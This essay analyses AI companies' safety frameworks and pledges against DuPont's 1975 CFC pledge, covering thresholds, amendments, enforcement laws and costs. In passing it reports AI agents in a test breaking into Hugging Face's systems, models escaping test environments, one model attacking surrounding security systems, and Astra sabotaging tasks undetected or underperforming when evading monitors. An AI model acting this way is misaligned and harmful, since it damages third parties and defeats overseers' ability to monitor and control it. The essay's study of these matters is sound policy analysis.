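OpenAI and Anthropic set different thresholds for the danger of AI self-improvement. OpenAI would rate a model Critical if it sped up progress enough to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is met if the pace of progress only doubles. Each company also has an alternative test, based on whether AI can do its researchers' work. The baselines differ, but a threefold acceleration would probably cross Anthropic's threshold and not OpenAI's.

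### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on April 17, also starts from levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without further protections. It is the fourth version in two years. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the newsletter Frontier Risk, credits the company with tighter security against insiders and well-funded criminals, but calls the new governance section thin and finds that the company still relies on its own judgment with little outside accountability.

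Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, announced in April 2026, first defines catastrophic outcomes involving cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. Meta then assesses whether a model could cause one. Under its previous framework, Meta promised to stop development if a model reached the "critical" threshold and the company could not reduce the risk.

The table compares these frameworks with DuPont's ad. Entries marked "2025" show wording from the company's earlier frameworks.

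| | DuPont's ad, 1975 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "health hazard" through ozone depletion | A model crosses one of four capability thresholds | A model reaches High or Critical in one of three areas | A model reaches a listed level of ability | A model could bring about a listed catastrophe |
| Evidence standard | "Reputable evidence" shows it | Tests and other evidence; a "strong argument" for safety | Tests plus "holistic judgment" | Tests plus the company's judgment | The company's assessment of the risk |
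| Judge | None named | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes also board and trust | Leadership, advised by an internal group | The company | The company |
| Promised action | "Prepared to stop production" | Maintain safeguards; delay highly capable models in two situations | Hold back release at High; also halt development at Critical until it has specified safeguards | Hold back general release until managers accept the safety case (2025) | Stop development if it cannot reduce a critical risk (2025) |
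| Deadlines | None | A risk report every 3 to 6 months | Testing before release | Review before general release (2025) | None for stopping (2025) |
| Who may amend it | Not stated | The board, after consulting the trust | The company | The company | The company |
| Does it lapse if competitors go ahead? | No such condition | The promises to delay largely do | OpenAI may lower safeguards, within limits | Adoption "may depend" on other developers (2025) | No express clause, but a "critical" model had to "uniquely" enable a catastrophe (2025) |

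### Competitors and amendments

DuPont's pledge had no exception for competitors, although Allied Chemical and others could have made up some of the lost supply. DuPont raised the problem later, when it argued for a treaty that would bind everyone. Anthropic's 2023 policy also had no exception for ordinary competitors, but the current frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI both include one. These exceptions weaken the promises, but the companies are probably also being more honest about when they would keep them.

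OpenAI limits its exception more tightly than the others. It may relax its safeguards only if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and stay more protective than the other company. If every developer followed this rule, none could undercut the rest. But one careless developer that didn't follow it could still lead all the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own level.

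The word "uniquely" in Meta's 2025 framework could have had a similar effect without any clause on competitors. If a competitor had already released a model that could help cause the same catastrophe, Meta could have argued that its own model did not uniquely enable that catastrophe.

A company can amend its framework without outside permission. Anthropic has the most formal procedure. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the trust, and the company publishes the new text with a list of changes. But it need not publish before the day the change takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object. Anthropic had issued nine versions by July 2026, five of them that year.

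Frequent changes to these promises can be sensible when the technology moves this fast, but a company might amend a condition just as it is about to be met. DuPont did something similar in 1986, without formally amending its pledge, when it denied that there was an "immediate" hazard.

### One threshold, from test to release

OpenAI's decisions about its model Astra in August and September 2026 show how much of this depends on judgment. The threshold at issue was Critical for cybersecurity. A model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

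OpenAI first used its discretion in choosing the tests. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write working attacks for known flaws. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August. Astra did far better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

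On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical. This low standard of evidence favored caution. OpenAI treated the uncertainty as a reason to tighten security and pause internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements, whereas DuPont had treated uncertainty as a reason to keep making CFCs.

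OpenAI also decided how much to pause. By August 18 it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In this kind of training, a model practices tasks and gets rewards for doing well. The largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller runs and some work on Astra continued under stricter controls. The company restarted the large run on August 28.

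The test results were only one reason for the two-week pause. OpenAI attributes it mainly to an incident shortly beforehand, in which AI agents taking one of the company's cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. The pause was therefore triggered at least partly by actual harm, although the capability threshold was supposed to trigger it.

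On September 1 OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. Experts had watched it take over a computer through a hardened browser and gain full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI judged that this amounted to "many" critical systems, though a company that wanted to avoid its commitment could have argued that two examples were not many.

OpenAI also had to define the safeguards a Critical model needed, because the 2025 framework had not specified them. In its September 1 announcement, the company said safeguards had to "robustly prevent" malicious users from carrying out serious attacks with Astra, and had to detect and contain harmful actions the model took on its own. OpenAI judged in the same announcement that its safeguards were good enough for release, so outsiders had no chance to debate the standard before the company applied it.

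OpenAI had the most discretion in judging whether the safeguards were sufficient. In tests where users tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. But attackers can try more than once, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would get past the refusals about 83 percent of the time. This overstates the danger, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has filters and account monitoring behind the refusals. Still, "sufficiently minimize" does not set a maximum for the combined failure rate.

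The evidence about Astra acting on its own was mixed. OpenAI built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. Sol attempted such an attack in 56 percent of cases when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could sometimes sabotage a task without being noticed.

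OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first warning and two days after confirming that the model was Critical. The company also chose the terms of release, under which only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber abilities at first, and defenders would get wider access later. OpenAI admitted that the limits would also block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

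Finally, OpenAI could change the rules for the next model. It had said on August 18 that it would revise the framework, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, describes a framework for training safeguards as still in progress.

### Testing for ability before harm

DuPont promised to act on evidence that CFCs were a health hazard, and in practice it waited until scientists had measured a loss of ozone. The AI developers' thresholds depend on what a model can do, so a company can reach one before anyone has been hurt.

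A comparable pledge in 1975 would have committed DuPont to stop making any gas that laboratory tests showed could release chlorine in the stratosphere and destroy ozone. Experiments already supported both steps, so DuPont would have had to act 13 years before the Ozone Trends Panel reported, without waiting for anyone to distinguish a small loss of ozone from natural variation.

The case for acting early is stronger where harm comes quickly or cannot be undone. OpenAI tracks only dangers of this kind. With CFCs, the world had time to see the damage and limit it, though many people developed skin cancer as a result. A society might not have that time after someone releases an engineered virus, so waiting for measured harm could mean waiting until the catastrophe had happened.

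A promise to test before release also makes the company bear the financial cost of delay. DuPont could keep selling CFCs while scientists argued, so it made money from each year of uncertainty. A developer that has promised to finish testing a model before releasing it loses sales while it decides. This partly makes up for the lack of fixed deadlines in most of the frameworks.

It works less well inside the company. A developer has to at least partly train a model before testing it, so the dangerous ability already exists when the model crosses the threshold. Someone could steal the model, or it could do harm during the tests, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. OpenAI had not classed any model involved in that incident as Critical. Developers can also use an unreleased model for their own research while they study it, in which case a delay sets them back much less.

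### Inconclusive tests and vague thresholds

The main objection to capability thresholds is that a test may not show whether a model has crossed one. A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found how to bring it out. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A model might also underperform on purpose, and Astra could do this undetected when researchers pushed it to evade the monitors.

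Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30 percent chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and that a test catches 80 percent of the models that have it and never gives a false alarm. If the model passes, there is still about an 8 percent chance that it is dangerous. If the test catches only half of the dangerous models, the chance is about 18 percent. A developer has to decide whether the remaining chance is low enough, but the frameworks do not set a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on an online forum, makes the same complaint about OpenAI's safeguards. It argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the company does not state how sure it has to be that the safeguards work.

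More precise rules also have problems. Anthropic used to list the specific controls that each future level of ability would require, but dropped the lists because it found them "overly rigid". Tests also go out of date quickly. Once a model scores 100 percent, as Astra did on ExploitBench, the test can no longer distinguish it from a stronger one. Anthropic now asks for a strong argument instead, and admits that developers may have very different ideas of what a good argument is.

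Even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Anthropic gives the example of a field in which more computing power and better methods together make training 9 times as effective each year. Doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one, making training 81 times as effective in a year.

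Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help, and AI kept it at ninefold. AI would then have doubled the speed of progress, but the overall trend would look unchanged. Anthropic decided in July 2026 that this would not count, because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. That is a reasonable reading, but it was not clear from the earlier text, and Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

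## How AI developers' pledges have held from 2023 to 2026

When Anthropic first found breaches of its safety framework, they were small, and it reported them itself. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and found four shortfalls, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on the policy's web page. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it had skipped some basic techniques for bringing out what a model can do. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the deadline to six months so that testers would not have to rush.

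### The safeguards of May 2025

A more serious test came on May 22, 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Its policy called for stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, once a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had ruled this out for every earlier model. It said it had not established whether Opus 4 could do this, but it could not rule it out, so it adopted the safeguards. They included filters to block dangerous requests and tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that its modeling suggested a user might be able to make something like a more dangerous flu.

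The pledge worked in this case, before anyone was hurt. Keeping it also required fairly little sacrifice, because Anthropic had been preparing the safeguards since at least the previous autumn and released the model on the day it announced them.

But eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed what the safeguards had to protect against. The security standard had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee from stealing the model. It reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. That may be right, but the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected at the time that a company should not quietly weaken a standard just before it has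 to meet it.

Two months before the release, Anthropic had also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below, saying that the thresholds did not group naturally into levels. Dropping it left the company freer to decide later what would count as the next trigger.

### Dropping the promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic came close to another threshold, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to produce an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks of the model pursuing harmful goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. On February 10 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold. But it added that a crossing was getting harder to rule out and that its assessments were "more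 subjective than we would like."

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy. As GovAI describes it, Anthropic replaced that threshold with a higher one, a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and dropped its promise of an affirmative case. It also removed its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable.

In May 2025, Anthropic acted because it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. In February 2026, it decided that a doubtful case fell below a threshold, then removed that threshold. Anthropic had probably been rewriting its policy for some time, so the doubtful case may not have prompted the removal. It also published a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage, which included some of the same material as an affirmative case.

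Anthropic rewrote its policy mainly because of competition, since pausing alone could leave the least careful developers in front. GovAI reports a second reason, that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit it had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could oblige the company to pause. DuPont had the same incentive as long as it decided for itself whether its pledge applied.

The promise had also been weaker than many people thought. The 2023 version allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, but in October 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception to apply whenever another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes that readers could easily see the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast". GovAI says Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

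News outlets treated the change as a reversal. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." Critics could answer that the competition was foreseeable, since Anthropic already had several strong competitors when it made the promise in 2023. Anthropic also conceded in its new policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

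GovAI's researchers were also critical at first. They thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They later accepted it because they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. In their view, the company could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly.

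But Anthropic could also have kept the promise and let an outside body decide when the exception applied. This would have addressed GovAI's worry that a company using the exception would be tempted to understate the danger of its model. GovAI notes that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

Anthropic has so far kept several of the smaller promises it made in place of the pause. It promised a report on its models' risks every three to six months and published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, six months after the first. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it also met its goal of finding at least as many ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. It met that goal on October 6, almost three months early. These promises have dates, which makes them easier to check than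 DuPont's, but they would not stop a dangerous model.

The dispute returned on November 18, 2026, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when a group of researchers and public figures released a statement calling it "not a safe AI company." The signers, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Max Tegmark, president of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the organizers also cited the dropped promise to pause. Changing the policy had therefore cost Anthropic some trust, as GovAI had expected. The share sale still raised a record $81 billion.

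### The training delay of November 2026

Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the company's recent actions as first steps toward following rules that he wants Congress to make law. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces the passage on the delay. In it, Amodei says that Anthropic had decided the next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it then had, and that no incident had prompted this. (Alignment means making a model's behavior match what people want.)

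Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to safety work. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on a separate pause, in which Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse filters. Some coverage, including Johnson's, treated the two delays as one.

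It is unclear whether any pledge required the training delay. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, requires a delay only after a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic may have been close to that threshold. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help. But the estimate covered only well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns AI's abilities as a whole and is measured against progress before AI contributed much to research.

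Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, also reports that Anthropic had put part of the policy into effect, and attributes this to the Financial Times. Even if that part was the research threshold, neither of the policy's two conditions for a delay seems to have been met. Amodei wrote that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic was probably not far enough ahead. It would also have been hard to show that every close competitor had strong safeguards, after a summer in which models from several companies, including Anthropic, escaped from test environments.

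So probably no pledge required the training delay. In April, Anthropic had amended the policy to make clear that it could pause even when the policy did not require it to. A pledge came closer to requiring the release pause, since Anthropic had promised to keep its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as before. But Amodei said the filters fell short of what more capable models needed, which is a higher standard than Anthropic had promised.

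In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and in November it held back a model even though no promise required it to. Its managers may be more cautious than their written commitments require, which counts in their favor. But the company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes without breaking its word. The critics' statement may have influenced the announcement, much as the senators' letter may have hurried DuPont. The statement is less likely to explain the delay itself, because Anthropic had been due to start pretraining that month and may already have decided to wait.

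The delay may have little effect on the danger, because Anthropic's other research continues and much of the progress arrives anyway. Lifland (2026) discussed the size of the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The median estimate from the group's model is that the delay puts off dangerous abilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

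Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland expects this to do more, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company keeps it up. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by about 37 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers even this wait hopelessly inadequate and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

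These estimates measure only time. Better security could still help a lot if it is in place before there is a more dangerous model to steal. But outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and needed its computers for the next stage anyway. Another thought an employee would expose such a pretense. Anthropic now also has outside evaluators from METR and other organizations working inside the company. Amodei (2026) promised this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and they had started by the end of November.

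Amodei's November essay also contains a conditional pledge. He writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is even looser than the pledge in DuPont's advertisement, which at least mentioned evidence, because it depends on what Amodei and his colleagues believe.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

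In July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. It gave the team four years to solve the problem. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received anything close to that share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI dissolved the team that month. The promise was precise, but only people inside the company could see how it divided its computing power, so the public learned of the shortfall through leaks.

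OpenAI has kept its promises better when they concerned a particular model. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT Agent with its High-level safeguards against biological misuse, although it had no definitive evidence that the model was dangerous enough to need them. Anthropic had made much the same decision two months earlier. OpenAI also paused part of its training in August 2026, before it released Astra.

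Google's clearest lapse concerned disclosure. At the 2024 Seoul summit, it promised to be open about how it tested its models for severe risks. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, and published a short safety document about three weeks later. That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its promise. Google, which had labeled the first release "experimental", replied that it was meeting its commitments. The Seoul text does not specify whether an experimental release counts or how soon a report must follow.

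When a pledge includes a date, there is less room to argue about whether the company kept it. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and said it would revise it within three months. It missed the deadline in May, which a watchdog group noticed within days, and published the finished version in August.

### How the companies score

Three larger assessments compare the companies by a common standard. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the eight promises that the Biden administration obtained from them in 2023. They turned each promise into specific questions and looked for public evidence of compliance. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. On the promise to protect model weights from theft, the average was 17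 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

A company that protected its weights well but disclosed nothing, perhaps for security reasons, would also have scored zero. So the low score shows that outsiders could not confirm that companies kept the promise, not that companies broke it.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. The criteria are demanding, and some may suit nuclear power or aviation better than AI, where the tests change every few months. But the results suggest that a developer could keep every promise in its framework and still manage risk poorly.

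The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 covers conduct as well as promises. A panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, and Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+. The institute campaigns for slower AI development, and its president, Tegmark, later signed the statement against Anthropic, so the choice of indicators may reflect the institute's views.

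None of these scores measures whether a company would stop if its pledge's condition were met, which matters most for a pledge like DuPont's. That situation has rarely arisen, and researchers cannot simulate it by studying published documents.

### What the law now requires

DuPont's advertisement fit no existing legal ground for enforcing a promise. California created such a ground for AI developers with SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The law covers developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with very large amounts of computing power. It requires them to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company that breaks its framework can owe up to $1 million per violation. The state's attorney general does not have to prove that anyone relied on the framework or that the company meant to deceive.

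The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027, and largely follows California's law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the act that December, and the final text does not include the ban.

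The European Union's AI Act applies to any developer that offers its models in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Developers of the most capable models have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2, 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to write a safety framework, decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if its risks stay within that level. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the act.

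| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | In force, with fines possible since August |
| Must the company follow its framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed the code |
| Must it hold back a dangerous model? | Only if its framework says so | Only if its framework says so | Under the code, if the risk exceeds the company's own limit |
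| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| May it rewrite its framework? | Yes, if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days | Yes, on similar terms | Yes, but signers must send the new text to the EU's AI Office |

Europe could fine a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue up to $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The American penalties alone are too small to change such a company's decision. They may still matter because a lawsuit would publicly establish that the company had broken its word, which nobody ever did in DuPont's case.

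All these laws let a company write most of its own promise and amend it later. In California, a company has up to 30 days after a change to publish the new text and its reasons, so it could weaken its framework and release a model before the public sees the change.

A company can also keep its best-known promises out of the enforceable document. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says that the company handles legal requirements such as SB 53 in separate documents, and GovAI notes that Anthropic has published a compliance framework to do this. The law therefore probably requires Anthropic to follow that framework rather than the better-known policy, although the ban on misleading statements could still cover what the policy says.

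An early dispute over SB 53 concerned the wording of OpenAI's safety framework. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and treated it as having reached the High threshold for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had not applied the extra safeguards its framework required against such a model acting harmfully on its own. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also work alone for long periods, which it believed this one could not do. Outsiders had quickly noticed the possible breach, but OpenAI had the first say on what its own ambiguous sentence meant.

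### What keeping the promise costs

The law now backs parts of the frameworks, but the pessimistic view is that they will still fail when they matter, because AI developers have far more to lose than DuPont did. CFCs brought in about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue in 1988, and the company expected to sell substitutes. Anthropic and OpenAI earn nearly all their money from AI models. Google and Meta have large advertising businesses, so withholding a model would threaten a smaller part of their income.

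Suppose that 30 percent of a developer's annual revenue depends on selling its newest model, because those customers would otherwise switch to a rival. A six-week launch delay would lose the developer about 3.5 percent of a year's revenue. If half of that would have been spent on computing, the net loss is about 1.7 percent. In the earlier worked example for 1988, keeping the pledge cost DuPont $5 million a year on revenue of $30 billion, or less than 0.02 percent. Relative to its revenue, the developer would lose about 100 times as much in six weeks as DuPont would have lost in a year.

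In that example, being caught would cost the developer 0.2 percent of its revenue, so it would break its promise even if it was certain to be caught. If it faced the maximum European fine, it would keep the promise only if it thought the chance of paying was above about 58 percent. A one-year launch delay would cost 15 percent of revenue, five times the maximum fine.

Competitors make the problem worse. By 1988 the Montreal Protocol had limited how much the other CFC makers could produce, but nothing limits an AI developer's competitors in the same way. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways for everyone to slow down together.

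One reply to this argument is that DuPont had to give up its product for good, whereas a developer usually has to wait only until its safeguards are ready and can keep selling older models in the meantime. Better safeguards are the equivalent of DuPont's substitutes, and developers have so far produced them, or judged that they had, within weeks, as OpenAI did with Astra. This reply is weaker for a danger that nobody knows how to control.

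A delay in training may also hurt a company less than a delay in selling. If Lifland's estimate of two to three days is right, the delay set Anthropic back very little technically. Critics cite the estimate as evidence that the delay achieved little, but it is also evidence that developers could tolerate more such delays. Investors did not seem worried either. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, though a single day's rise can have many causes.

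Amodei argues that caution can help a company compete. He says many recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that rivals become interested in the practice once they hear this. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that this happens but argues that the larger problem is that Anthropic, by staying in front, also pushes its rivals to build dangerous systems sooner. He adds that the safety practices they copy from it are still "woefully inadequate".

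The most promising reply is that governments can make such pledges easier to keep by binding everyone, as the Montreal Protocol did for DuPont. In his essay, Amodei calls for a law that would block the training or release of models above certain thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. But DuPont had promised to stop whether or not its competitors did, and it kept making CFCs while it waited for a treaty.
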